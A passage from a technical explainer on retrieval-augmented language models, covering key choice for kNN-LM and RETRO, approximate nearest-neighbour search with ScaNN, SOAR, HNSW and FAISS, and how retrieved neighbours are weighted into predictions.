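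The original kNN-LM results also give a reason for doubt. Li and colleagues measured the vectors before normalisation, a and y in the notation above. Khandelwal and colleagues used those two as keys and got perplexities of 17.06 and 17.07. If their model had a large gap in dispersion like GPT-2's, the gap made almost no difference to how well the vectors worked as keys. The gain came from normalising a, and dispersion measured before that step can't reflect it.

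More fundamentally, a datastore needs contexts with the same continuation to be closer together than other contexts, and dispersion, as an average over random pairs, contains almost no information about that. Replacing every hidden state with random numbers would push dispersion close to 1 and make the neighbours worthless. In one experiment, Li and colleagues collected 500 groups of 100 contexts from WikiText-103, where the contexts in each group were all followed by the same ten words, and tracked their vectors in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model during training. The groups moved apart, which should help a search, but so did the contexts within each group, which should hurt it, and both changes raise dispersion.

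Spreading vectors out seems to matter for the base model. When Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with a penalty for spreading its vectors out, its perplexity after 1,000 steps was 101.7, compared with 83.0 without the penalty. Rewarding spread instead gave 82.0. Neither run used a datastore. For choosing a key, dispersion is best used as a quick way to pick candidate keys to test directly.

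### Middle layers

All the kNN-LM keys so far come from the last two layers. Research on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts, suggests that earlier layers may work better. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested vectors from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, clustering them and reranking search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

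Next-token lookup most likely differs because it needs a different kind of similarity. For clustering, "the morning train from Marseille to" and "the morning train from Marseille because" belong together, since both are about the same journey. In a datastore they should be far apart, because different words tend to follow them. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer may be too specialised for the model's training task. That is a defect for most uses, but it would suit a kNN-LM, because the training task is also next-token prediction.

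The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. The best kNN-LM key also comes from before the end of the network, though only one step before, just before the last feed-forward update prepares the vector for the output layer. Both sets of results suggest that the final output is too specialised, but they differ in how far back the best key is. Neither Khandelwal and colleagues nor Bhardwaj and colleagues tried a middle layer, so their experiments can't rule one out.

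Skean and colleagues also measured how many independent directions the vectors spread across at each stage within a layer. The sums, like a and y, spread across far fewer directions than the vectors at other stages, including the normalised input to self-attention. This fits the large effect of normalisation. Since normalisation mostly rescales a vector, one would expect this difference if a few large coordinates dominated the sums.

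### Frozen keys for chunks

RETRO uses one key for each 64-token chunk and computes it with a separate network, BERT. BERT is an older transformer that reads a passage in both directions and was trained to fill in missing words. It produces a vector for each token in the chunk, and Borgeaud and colleagues average these vectors to get the key. They compare keys by squared Euclidean distance, as in kNN-LM.

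Averaging would be a bad choice for a kNN-LM, because the last few tokens largely determine what comes next, but each makes up only one sixty-fourth of the average. RETRO can use averaging because its network takes the retrieved passages as input, so a passage on the right subject can be useful even if its next word is wrong.

RETRO's keys come from BERT, whose parameters stay frozen throughout RETRO's training, so the key for each of the roughly 9.4 billion chunks in the training datastore has to be computed only once. This makes training at that scale practical. If the keys came from the network being trained, every update would change the vector for every stored chunk, and the developers would have to recompute the keys repeatedly.

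A training chunk always produces the same query, and the datastore's keys don't change, so the search always returns the same neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore ran all the searches before training and saved the results with the training data. Searching during training would have been too slow to keep up.

Because the key network is separate, developers can also swap it. In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) rebuilt RETRO with Sentence-BERT, which needs less compute than BERT and produces shorter vectors. Retrieval still lowered the loss on their validation text by 11%. They did not compare this with a BERT version, so the result shows only that the method does not depend on a particular key network.

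A kNN-LM's keys also stay fixed unless the base model changes. If the model is trained further, its new queries might not match the old keys, and it might need a new datastore. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided building one by using adapters, small trainable networks inserted into each layer while the original parameters stay fixed. They adapted GPT-2 to seven kinds of text, including news, fiction and scientific papers, and used the adapted model's queries to search a billion Wikipedia keys from the original model. The old keys still worked, and the true next token appeared among the neighbours slightly more often for all seven kinds of text. The largest rise was on scientific papers, from 77.5% to 79.9%.

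They also improved the scoring without changing the keys. They trained a small network to raise the scores of neighbours with the right next token, using the query and each neighbour's key and next token as input. On one set of news articles, this raised the share of tokens for which the neighbours beat the base model from 30% to 45%, so the keys contain some useful information that distance doesn't capture. But perplexity fell only from 21.64 to 21.32, which suggests that the neighbours beat the base model by only a small margin on most of the additional tokens.

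### Training the keys

Ordinary training does not explicitly optimise a model to place similar contexts close together, so its hidden states work as keys only as a by-product of learning to predict the next token. *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation* (Zhong, Lei and Chen, 2022) introduced TRIME, a training method that makes this closeness an explicit goal.

Models train on batches, groups of text segments processed together. TRIME treats the other positions in a batch as a miniature datastore and computes the probability of a token w after a context c as

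$$P(w \mid c) \propto \exp\big(E_w \cdot f(c)\big) + \sum_{j:\, x_j = w} \exp\!\left(\frac{g(c) \cdot g(c_j)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction, where E_w is the output layer's vector for w and f(c) is the final hidden state. The sum covers the contexts c_j in the batch whose next token x_j was w. Their keys, g(c_j), have n coordinates and are again the inputs to the last feed-forward network. Zhong and colleagues also found that these inputs work better than the network's output. Training raises the probability of the true token, partly by moving the current context's vector towards those of contexts with the same next token and away from the rest. The keys in the batch are computed anew at each step, so each update can adjust them as well as the query.

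A random batch would contain few similar contexts, so Zhong and colleagues filled each batch with segments that shared many words. This approximated the neighbours that a real search would return, with less computation. After training, they built a full datastore from WikiText-103.

| System (all with 247 million parameters) | Ordinary training | TRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Recent text only, no datastore | 18.26 | 17.76 |
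| Datastore and recent text, approximate distances | 16.23 | 15.41 |
| Datastore and recent text, exact distances | 15.79 | 15.37 |

These are test perplexities, and the 15.79 is Khandelwal and colleagues' original result with a cache. TRIME has lower perplexity in every comparison, but better keys may not be the main reason. With exact distances, its advantage in loss is 0.027, almost the same as with no datastore. Trained keys do appear to have a clear advantage when distances are approximate. Approximation raises TRIME's perplexity by only 0.04, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary kNN-LM, though part of that difference may come from comparing two separate kNN-LM runs.

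Zhong et al. measured similarity by a scaled inner product, which gave them more stable training and better results, whereas Khandelwal et al. and Bhardwaj et al. had found Euclidean distance better. The findings are compatible because a model trained with a given measure can learn vectors that suit it, while keys from an ordinary model have to be used as they are.

Another, much simpler change is to penalize the squared size of the hidden states during training. *Regularized Training of Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Ton, Talbott and colleagues, 2021) found that this made a kNN lookup added afterwards work better. The improvement came mainly from common words, with no loss on rare ones.

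Training can also make keys easier to search. *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) used a translation model with a datastore of 21 million keys, taken from the model's last feed-forward layer, and added a training term that pushed the keys to point in more varied directions. The system ran about five times as fast. Translation quality stayed the same, which is further reason not to treat dispersion as a measure of how good a key is.

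## Approximate nearest-neighbour search and ScaNN

An exact search takes the inner product of the query with every key in the datastore. With a billion keys of 1,024 numbers each, a third as many keys as in Khandelwal and colleagues' largest datastore, this would take 1,024 multiplications per key, or about a trillion per query. The 247-million-parameter base model needs roughly one multiplication per parameter to predict a token, so the search would take about 4,000 times as much arithmetic as the prediction. At four bytes per number, the processor would also have to read 4.1 terabytes from memory for each token.

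Approximate search takes far less computation than exact search because it doesn't have to find every true neighbour. Recall is the fraction of true neighbours it finds. For example, a search that returns 922 of the 1,024 nearest keys has a recall of 90%.

*Accelerating Large-Scale Inference with Anisotropic Vector Quantization* (Guo, Sun et al., 2019) describes the method behind ScaNN, Google's open-source search library. It divides the problem into scoring fewer keys and scoring each key faster.

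### Scoring fewer keys

The usual way to score fewer keys is to sort them into partitions in advance, typically with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts from randomly chosen centres, assigns each key to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its keys, and repeats the last two steps until the partitions hardly change. At query time, the search compares the query with the centres and scores only the keys in the few partitions whose centres match it best.

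With n keys in c equal partitions, of which the search opens t, the number of comparisons is

$$c + \frac{t\,n}{c}$$

More partitions mean more centres to compare but fewer keys in each partition. For t = 1, the total number of comparisons is smallest when c is the square root of n, which for a billion keys is about 31,600 partitions of 31,600 keys each. The square root is only a starting point, because searching one partition is rarely enough and smaller partitions spread a query's neighbours over more partitions. In *Best practices for tuning ScaNN indexes*, Google Cloud advises users whose searches are too slow to try larger multiples of the square root.

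In very large datastores, comparing the query with every centre is itself slow. Clustering the centres too reduces the number of comparisons and gives a tree whose leaves are the partitions. Google Cloud's *ScaNN Index reference* recommends about 100 vectors per leaf, or a million leaves for 100 million vectors, and describes a further tree level for larger collections.

### Scoring each key from a short code

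Quantization replaces a vector with the index of a similar vector, called a codeword, in a fixed list called a codebook. A single codebook would have to be enormous to represent a billion keys well. Product quantization avoids this by cutting each vector into pieces and using a separate small codebook for the pieces at each position.

For example, a 1,024-number key can be cut into 64 pieces of 16 numbers, with 256 codewords for each piece. One byte can identify any of 256 codewords, so the key shrinks from 4,096 bytes to 64. The codebooks together hold only as many numbers as 256 full keys, but their codewords can combine in 256⁶⁴ ways.

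The codes also speed up scoring, because an inner product is a sum over pieces. Take vectors of four numbers, cut in half. The codewords for the first half are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and those for the second half are (−2, −2) and (2, 2). The key (0.9, 1.2, −1.8, −2.1) becomes (1, 1, −2, −2). When the query (1, 2, 0, 1) arrives, the search first computes the inner product of each half with each codeword:

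| Half of the query | First codeword | Second codeword |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 2 |

The key's code selects the second entry in the top row and the first entry in the bottom row, so its estimated score is 3 − 2 = 1, compared with an exact score of 1.2. The search fills in the table once per query, then scores each key with one lookup per piece and no multiplications.

For the 64-byte codes, filling in the table takes 262,144 multiplications, as many as scoring 256 keys exactly. Each key then needs 64 lookups instead of 1,024 multiplications. Guo and colleagues point out that short codes also reduce the time the processor spends waiting for data from memory.

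The two savings multiply. The table below gives the number of operations needed to search a billion keys split into 31,623 partitions when the search opens 32 of them. One operation is a multiplication or a lookup, together with the addition that follows it.

| Search | Keys scored | Operations per query |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 billion | 1,024 billion |
| Partitions, uncompressed keys | 1 million | 1.07 billion |
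| Partitions, 64-byte codes | 1 million | 0.10 billion |

Partitioning cuts the work by a factor of almost 1,000, and the codes cut it by another factor of 11. Comparing the query with the centres takes a third of the remaining work, which a tree would reduce.

### Graph search

HNSW, short for "hierarchical navigable small world", uses a layered graph instead of partitions. It links each key to a few dozen others, most of them close by. The bottom layer contains every key, and each higher layer contains a small random sample of the layer below. A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to whichever linked key is closest to the query. When no linked key is closer, it drops down a layer and continues from there. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest keys found so far, follows the links from each, and stops when they no longer improve the list. A longer list gives higher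 recall but takes more time.

To add a key, HNSW searches for it as if it were a query and links it to the keys it finds. It leaves out the link between key A and the new key if A already links to a key B that is closer to each of them than they are to each other, because a search can then get from A to the new key through B.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for Modern AI*, estimate that the number of keys a graph search visits grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size. Each tenfold increase in the datastore would then add about the same number of steps. But each visit requires a full-length comparison with every linked key, so the uncompressed vectors must be quickly accessible, along with the links. Building the graph is also slow because every insertion involves a search. And because the links lead to unpredictable places in memory,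 the processor can't read ahead as it can when it scans a partition from beginning to end.

### The steps of a ScaNN query

ScaNN combines partitions with product quantization and adds a final check. NVIDIA's *ScaNN*, the documentation for an experimental program that builds ScaNN indexes on graphics processors, describes the parts of an index, which a query uses in three steps.

1. ScaNN compares the query with the partition centres and selects the best partitions.
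2. It estimates the score of every key in those partitions from a short code. The code represents the key's residual, which is the difference between the key and the centre of its partition.
3. It takes the keys with the best estimates, scores them again with more precise copies of the vectors and returns the best of them.

Residuals work well in the second step because of a simple identity. If a key x has centre c and residual r, then

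$$q \cdot x = q \cdot c + q \cdot r$$

ScaNN has already computed q · c in the first step, so it only has to estimate q · r. Residuals usually have much smaller norms than the keys, so a code of the same size represents them with less error.

Because of the third step, the codes only have to get the true neighbours onto the shortlist, not put the keys in exactly the right order. By default, Google Cloud's database service makes the shortlist 50 times as long as the number of results requested. For a kNN-LM that retrieves 1,024 neighbours, that would be 51,200 keys. Scoring them would take about 52 million multiplications, which would add about half to the 0.10 billion operations in the table above, so a developer would probably choose a shorter list.

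The precise copies can use four, two or even one byte per number. They take up far more space than the codes, but ScaNN reads them only for the keys on the shortlist.

Many settings depend on the hardware. *SOAR* (Sun, Simcha and colleagues, 2024) used codebooks with only 16 codewords, because processors can look up many entries of such small tables with a single instruction. It split each 100-number word vector into pieces of two numbers, which reduced the vector from 400 bytes to a 25-byte code. PyPI's *ScaNN* page lists version 1.4.2 of the library, which runs on both Intel-type and ARM processors and supports Euclidean distance as well as inner products.

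### ScaNN's anisotropic loss

Most quantization methods choose the codeword closest to the original vector. Guo and colleagues show that this minimises the average squared error in the inner product if queries are equally likely to point in any direction. But most of the query-key pairs in that average are unrelated, and an error in a key's score doesn't change the search results if the key scores far too low to be a neighbour. ScaNN therefore counts only the errors for queries whose true inner product with the key is at least some threshold T.

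Let e be the quantization error, the difference between a stored vector x and its codeword. Split it into a part parallel to x and a part orthogonal (at right angles) to it:

$$e_\parallel = \frac{e \cdot x}{\|x\|^2}\,x, \qquad e_\perp = e - e_\parallel$$

Now take a random query q of length 1 whose inner product with x is t. The part of q that lies along x has length t/‖x‖, and it picks up the parallel error. The rest of q has a squared length of 1 − t²/‖x‖², spread evenly over the other d − 1 dimensions, so on average only a small share of it lines up with the orthogonal error. The expected squared error in the score is

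$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q\cdot e)^2\big] = \frac{t^2}{\|x\|^2}\,\|e_\parallel\|^2 + \frac{1 - t^2/\|x\|^2}{d-1}\,\|e_\perp\|^2$$

The relative weight of the parallel error is the first coefficient divided by the second. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so almost all the queries that reach the threshold only just reach it. Setting t equal to T gives ScaNN's loss:

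$$\text{loss} = \eta\,\|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \eta \approx (d-1)\,\frac{(T/\|x\|)^2}{1-(T/\|x\|)^2}$$

"Anisotropic" means that the loss depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. For their main tests, Guo and colleagues used vectors of length 1 with 100 dimensions and a threshold of 0.2, so η = 99 × 0.04/0.96 = 4.125. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Averaging over queries above the threshold in 100 dimensions gives about 5.95, because their average t² is 0.057 rather than 0.04. They use the limit because it is easier to compute.

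To see how the choice of codeword changes, let x = (1, 0, …), where the dots stand for zeros, and suppose the codebook contains (0.8, 0, …) and (1, 0.3, …).

| Codeword | Squared parallel error | Squared orthogonal error | Ordinary loss | ScaNN's loss | Score for a query along x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, …) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.165 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0.3, …) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

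The ordinary loss is lower for (0.8, 0, …), which is closer to x but reduces the score from 1 to 0.8 for the query that best matches x. ScaNN's loss is lower for (1, 0.3, …), which leaves that score unchanged. ScaNN's codeword is less accurate for some other queries. For (0.6, 0.8, 0, …), the true score is 0.6, and ScaNN's codeword gives 0.84 while the other gives 0.48. But few random queries point so strongly in that one of the 99 directions at right angles to x.

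ScaNN also uses the loss to train the codewords. Suppose one codeword has to represent both (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which have length 1. The ordinary loss puts it at their average, (0.8, 0). A query that matches either vector exactly should score 1, but the average gives it only 0.64. With η = 4.125, the best codeword is (1.1, 0), which gives 0.88. The average of equal-length vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves unless they are identical, so ordinary codewords tend to underestimate the scores that matter most, and the new loss largely corrects this.

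The benefit of the loss depends on the length of the code. Guo and colleagues also tested a classifier with 670,091 classes, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers, the same length as an original kNN-LM key. The table shows how often the class with the highest true score also came first when ScaNN scored the classes from their codes.

| Code length | Ordinary loss | ScaNN's loss |
|---|---|---|
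| 32 bytes | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| 64 bytes | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| 128 bytes | 77.8% | 81.2% |
| 256 bytes | 78.2% | 87.5% |

At 64 bytes, the length that kNN-LM used, the improvement is less than one percentage point. With either loss and at every code length, the best class was among the top ten at least 99.5% of the time, so rescoring even a short list would remove most of the difference between the losses. The improved loss is more useful when the codes are long or when a system uses the estimated scores directly.

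### SOAR's second partition

The loss reduces errors within the partitions that ScaNN searches, but it can't recover a neighbour from a partition that ScaNN skips. Sun and Guo (2024), in a Google blog post also titled *SOAR*, explain when ScaNN is likely to miss a neighbour this way. ScaNN ranks a partition by q · c, where q is the query and c is the partition's centre. This differs from the key's true score by q · r, where r is the key's residual (the key minus c). If the query points in the same direction as r, q · c is much lower than the key's true score, so ScaNN may skip the partition.

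One solution is to list each key in two partitions, so that a search can find it through either one. This helps less if the second partition is the one with the next-closest centre, because that centre often lies in almost the same direction from the key, and the two partitions then tend to rank low for the same queries. Sun, Simcha and colleagues found this correlation in a standard set of about a million word vectors, and a stronger one between two sets of partitions trained separately.

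SOAR, short for "spilling with orthogonality-amplified residuals", chooses the second partition to complement the first. If r is the residual from the first centre and r′ the residual from a candidate for the second, SOAR picks the candidate with the smallest value of

$$\|r'\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\text{proj}_r\, r'\|^2$$

The second term is the squared length of the part of r′ parallel to r. This λ is a SOAR setting and is unrelated to kNN-LM's interpolation weight. When λ is zero, SOAR picks the next-closest centre.

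Suppose r = (1, 0), and two candidate centres leave residuals (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.2). The residual (1.1, 0) is shorter, with a squared length of 1.21 against 1.44. With λ = 1, its loss doubles to 2.42, while the loss of (0, 1.2) stays at 1.44, so SOAR picks the centre with residual (0, 1.2). For a query of length 1 along r, the first centre underestimates the key's score by 1. The next-closest centre would underestimate it by even more, 1.1, while the centre SOAR picks gives the exact score.

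The benefit grows with the size of the collection. Sun, Simcha and colleagues counted how many stored vectors a search had to read to find 95% of the 100 nearest neighbours. They used the word vectors and two Microsoft collections of a billion vectors each.

| Collection | One partition per vector | Two, next-closest | Two, SOAR | Reduction with SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 127,819 | 135,612 | 112,488 | 1.14 times |
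| Microsoft SPACEV | 69,050 | 47,050 | 20,550 | 3.36 times |
| Microsoft Turing | 145,900 | 82,100 | 33,800 | 4.32 times |

For the word vectors, also assigning each vector to its next-closest partition made the search worse, because it doubled the number of entries in the partitions and seldom helped. SOAR's advantage also depends on the recall target. On the Turing collection at 80% recall, it reduced the number of vectors read only from 4,500 to 3,400. Finding the last few neighbours requires by far the most reading. Without SOAR, going from 80% to 95% recall meant reading 32 times as many vectors.

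SOAR stores a second copy of each key's short code, but not of its precise vector. This made the index 7.7% larger for the word vectors and about 17% larger for the billion-vector collections.

### Speed comparisons with other libraries

Google released ScaNN in 2020 and promoted it mainly for its speed. The standard test was ANN-Benchmarks, a public comparison that plots how many queries each library answers per second at each level of recall. Sun (2020) reported in *Announcing ScaNN* that ScaNN handled about twice as many queries per second as the fastest of eleven other libraries at the same accuracy. The test used about 1.2 million word vectors of 100 numbers each and a single processor thread.

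With SOAR, ScaNN remained ahead on that test. Sun and Guo reported in 2024 that the only libraries with similar speed needed over ten times as much memory and 50 times as long to build their indexes.

On the billion-vector collections, the SOAR system had the highest speed per dollar but was not the fastest. At 90% recall on the Turing collection, it answered 32,608 queries per second on an ordinary 32-thread cloud server, while the fastest rival answered 584,293 on a $150,000 machine with eight graphics processors. Sun, Simcha and colleagues estimate that a server like theirs costs $2,741, which gives about 12 queries per second per dollar, compared with 4 for the graphics-processor machine. A graph-based system on a $14,664 machine reached 11, and because the $2,741 price is an estimate, the SOAR system's lead over it is too small to mean much. On SPACEV, the SOAR system led the graph-based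 system more clearly, 17 to 11.

ScaNN did much worse in a newer comparison. In 2026, Lu and colleagues tested it and other methods on collections of up to 100 million vectors, including text and image vectors of 384 to 3,072 numbers each from recent models. They sorted the methods into tiers, with 4 the best.

| Method | Type | Speed at a given recall | Time to build | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
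| ScaNN | Partitions and codes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| IVFPQ | Partitions and codes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| HNSW | Graph | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SymphonyQG | Graph with codes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PAG-Base | Graph with a quick distance test | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| PAG-Lite | Graph with a quick distance test | 3 | 4 | 4 |

PAG, Lu and colleagues' own method, searches a graph much as HNSW does, but uses a quick estimate to decide which keys get a full comparison. Usually fewer than one in five do. PAG answered up to five times as many queries per second as HNSW.

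Google's tests and the one by Lu and colleagues are hard to reconcile in detail. In each, the researchers' own method came first, and they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. Lu and colleagues also describe ScaNN as it appears in its original paper, so their ranking may leave out SOAR. Even so, a lead on 100-dimensional word vectors doesn't guarantee one on longer, newer vectors, and ScaNN can no longer be considered the fastest library in general.

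ScaNN's remaining strengths, a small index and a short building time, are important for a datastore with billions of entries. ScaNN also passed Lu and colleagues' checks on long vectors and on large numbers of results. The second check matters for a kNN-LM because it retrieves about a thousand neighbours at a time. SymphonyQG failed both checks, and its recall collapsed on vectors of 1,536 numbers or more because of an integer overflow in its code.

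### ScaNN on language-model data

Two of the retrieval systems described earlier used ScaNN. Yogatama and colleagues used it to search SPALM's token-level datastore, and Borgeaud and colleagues used it to search RETRO's chunks. A slow graph-building step would have been a serious obstacle for RETRO because its largest datastore had about 28 billion keys.

In *DReSD*, Gritta, Xue and Lampouras (2025) used ScaNN to speed up text generation by finding similar contexts and offering the model their continuations as drafts. Their datastores held between 19 million and 57 million tokens. The keys came from the final hidden states of Llama 2 models, which have 4,096 or 5,120 numbers each. Before passing them to ScaNN, the researchers rescaled each coordinate to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set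 of vectors varies most. They kept only the top 64 directions, leaving 64 numbers per key, and scaled the results to length 1.

The 64 numbers captured only 30% to 40% of the variation in the hidden states, but the search still worked. Gritta and colleagues scored the search by the position of the correct entry in the results, where 100 means the correct entry always came first.

| Numbers kept | Search score | Share of draft tokens accepted |
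|---|---|---|
| 32 | 85.5 | 20.1% |
| 64 | 93.6 | 22.5% |
| 96 | 94.2 | 22.8% |
| 128 | 94.2 | 23.0% |

Going from 64 to 128 numbers would have doubled the length of the vectors for almost no benefit. This result may not carry over to kNN-LM. A draft is useful if one of the retrieved continuations is right, but kNN-LM turns the distances into probabilities, and the lost detail might affect those distances more.

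Google Cloud's database service also shortens long vectors automatically. Its *ScaNN vector query performance overview* gives an example in which a fifth of the dimensions retain 90% of the information, a much smaller reduction than Gritta and colleagues made.

Approximate search can also help prepare training text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They trained a model to write one document of a pair from the other, then used it to produce more training text. To find the pairs, they represented each document by a quantized vector of length 1 and kept pairs whose inner product was above a threshold, which is the same kind of search that ScaNN performs. Their larger experiment drew on 50 billion tokens, or about 60 million documents, which form 1.8 quadrillion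 possible pairs. With the square-root rule, an index of this collection has about 7,750 leaves with 7,750 documents in each, and a search that opens ten leaves compares each document with about 0.1% of the collection.

### FAISS and the effect of approximate distances

The original kNN-LM used a different library, FAISS, from Facebook's AI research group. Khandelwal and colleagues trained 4,096 cluster centres on a random sample of a million keys and compressed every key to 64 bytes. Each query searched the 32 closest clusters. With WikiText-103's 103 million keys, a cluster holds about 25,000 on average, so each query is scored against about 800,000 keys, or 0.8% of the datastore.

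This is the same basic design as ScaNN's, with partitions and short codes, but without the anisotropic loss or the second partition. FAISS ranked the keys by Euclidean distance, which gives almost the same neighbours as the inner product when the keys have nearly equal length.

For most uses of nearest-neighbour search, a small error in distance would not matter if the search still returned the same neighbours. It matters in a kNN-LM because the distances determine how much weight each neighbour gets. In the example of the train from Marseille, suppose two neighbours for "Paris" have squared distances of 1 and 2, and one for "Lyon" has a squared distance of 3. If compression changes the "Lyon" neighbour's squared distance from 3 to 2, the search still returns the same three neighbours, but the probability of "Paris" calculated from them drops from 0.91 to 0.79.

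Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect of approximate distances on WikiText-103's validation text. The base model alone had a perplexity of 17.96. Retrieval lowered it to 16.5 with the distances that FAISS computed from the compressed keys, and to 16.06 when they recomputed the same neighbours' distances from the full-precision keys. The approximate distances therefore achieved about three quarters of the reduction in loss that the full-precision distances did.

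Compression may not explain the whole difference in results. Khandelwal and colleagues report that the FAISS distances were also not squared, while the recomputed ones were. Squaring changes how sharply the softmax favours the closest neighbours, so the comparison changed two things at once. It also doesn't measure the effect of missed neighbours, since FAISS chose the neighbours from the compressed keys in both cases.

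For their other texts, including the books and the 3-billion-token Wikipedia collection, Khandelwal and colleagues used the FAISS distances directly to save time. If those datastores behaved like WikiText-103's, more precise distances would have lowered perplexity further. Recomputing 1,024 distances takes only about a million multiplications, but the system has to keep the full-precision keys, which are 64 times as large as the codes.

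## How retrieved neighbours enter the prediction

Systems differ in how much of the network can use the retrieved neighbours. In a kNN-LM, no layer processes them, because they only adjust the network's output probabilities. Other designs mix them into the final hidden state, let several layers attend to them, or insert them into the input text, which the whole network processes.

### One λ for every token

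Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best value of λ, the neighbours' share of the final probability, was 0.25 for WikiText-103 but 0.65 for a Wikipedia model tested on books. The best value also rose with the size of the datastore.

The best value of λ, the weight given to the neighbours' prediction, also depends on how many neighbours are retrieved. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the original WikiText-103 model and retuned λ for shorter lists. With 1,024 neighbours, the best λ was 0.25 and validation perplexity was 16.06. With eight, they were 0.15 and 16.66, and with one, 0.05 and 17.10. A low λ makes sense for a single neighbour, which puts all its probability on one token and is often wrong.

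The temperature τ, which divides the distances before the softmax, is a second setting. In the example of the train from Marseille, "Paris" gets a neighbour probability of 0.91 with τ = 1, the value used in the original method. The probability rises to 0.98 with τ = 0.5 and falls to 0.81 with τ = 2. At very high temperatures, it approaches two thirds, the share of neighbours that name Paris.

Temperature controls how weight is divided among the neighbours, and λ sets their total weight in the prediction. If λ is fixed at 0.25, the neighbours get 25% of the weight whether they match the context closely or poorly. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that λ affects how much blending raises or lowers the true token's probability, but not whether it raises or lowers it. Once the true token is known, the best λ is 1 if the neighbours gave that token a higher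 probability than the base model did, and 0 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues calculated what this perfect choice would achieve on WikiText-103. Perplexity would be 14.23, compared with 19.17 for a fixed λ and 21.75 for the base model, so the fixed λ achieves only about 30% of the possible reduction in loss. No real system can reach 14.23, because the choice requires knowing the true next token. Choosing the better of two predictions in hindsight can also lower perplexity substantially even when one of them is poor. With feed-forward keys and inner products, a fixed λ lowered perplexity only to 21.10, yet the perfect choice gave 16.25. There is therefore room for improvement, but it is unclear from these figures how much of it a practical method could achieve.

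### Setting λ from the quality of the match

Drozdov and colleagues replaced the fixed λ with one that depends on how similar the closest neighbour is to the query. They sorted the validation tokens by this similarity, split them into 32 equal groups of about 6,800 tokens, and tuned λ separately for each group. At test time, the system uses the λ of the group that the closest neighbour's similarity falls into. No network needs training, and the tuning took less than five minutes once the neighbours had been saved.

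A low λ limits how much bad neighbours can raise the loss. When they give the correct token zero probability, the loss rises by only 0.05 at λ = 0.05, compared with 0.288 at λ = 0.25. A high λ increases the benefit from a close match. In the Anzac Day passage, where the neighbours gave "honour" a probability of 0.995, a λ of 0.9 would have raised its final probability to 0.90 instead of 0.27.

Drozdov and colleagues tested the method on WikiText-103 and on a collection of old books. They repeated both tests with restricted datastores, removing the entries in a 200-token window around any run of eight or more tokens that also appeared in the evaluation text.

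| Test text and datastore | No retrieval | Fixed λ | λ set by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, full datastore | 18.65 | 16.12 | 15.50 |
| WikiText-103, overlaps removed | 18.65 | 18.05 | 18.03 |
| Books, full datastore | 50.95 | 43.93 | 43.58 |
| Books, overlaps removed | 50.95 | 44.97 | 44.78 |

On WikiText-103, the adaptive λ lowered perplexity by 3.8%, to below the 15.79 that the original kNN-LM reached with a cache of recent text. On books, the improvement was only 0.8%. Removing the overlapping text from the WikiText-103 datastore left almost no benefit, so on that dataset the method seems to work mainly by giving retrieval more weight when it finds near copies. Simple word matching works nearly as well. Test perplexity was 15.54 when Drozdov and colleagues grouped tokens by how many words the current and retrieved contexts shared, with rare words counting more.

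Using two groups instead of 32 still gave over 40% of the improvement on validation text. The adaptive λ also makes short neighbour lists more useful. With eight neighbours, it reached a validation perplexity of 16.19, close to the 16.06 that a fixed λ achieved with 1,024.

*kNNProxy* (2026), a method for detecting machine-written text, sets k, the temperature and λ separately for each token. It estimates the retrieval error from the neighbours around the query, and relies more on those neighbours when the estimate is below the median.

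### SPALM's gate

SPALM brings the neighbours into the network itself, just before the output layer. It takes the next tokens of the closest stored contexts and looks up each one's vector in the output layer. Call these vectors y₁ to y_K, and let h_t be the final hidden state for the current context. SPALM then computes

$$m_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(y_k \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(y_j \cdot h_t)}\, y_k$$

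$$g_t = \sigma(w_g \cdot h_t), \qquad z_t = (1 - g_t) \odot m_t + g_t \odot h_t$$

The first line is a weighted average of the neighbours' token vectors, with more weight on tokens that fit the current hidden state. The second line computes a gate, g_t, from learned parameters w_g. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The hidden state passes through almost unchanged when the gate is close to 1 and is replaced by the weighted average when the gate is close to 0. The output layer computes the next-token probabilities from z_t as usual.

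SPALM uses the distances from the search to choose which tokens to retrieve, but not to weight them. Yogatama and colleagues added the distances to the formula in a preliminary experiment, and it didn't help.

Mixing vectors means that a neighbour can raise the probability of tokens other than its own. In one news passage, "Elizabeth Warren on" continued with "Friday", while the four neighbours continued with "Wednesday", "Tuesday", "Sunday" and "Monday". A kNN-LM with these neighbours would make "Friday" less likely. SPALM averages the vectors of these four days, and the average is probably close to the vector for "Friday", so the probability of "Friday" can rise.

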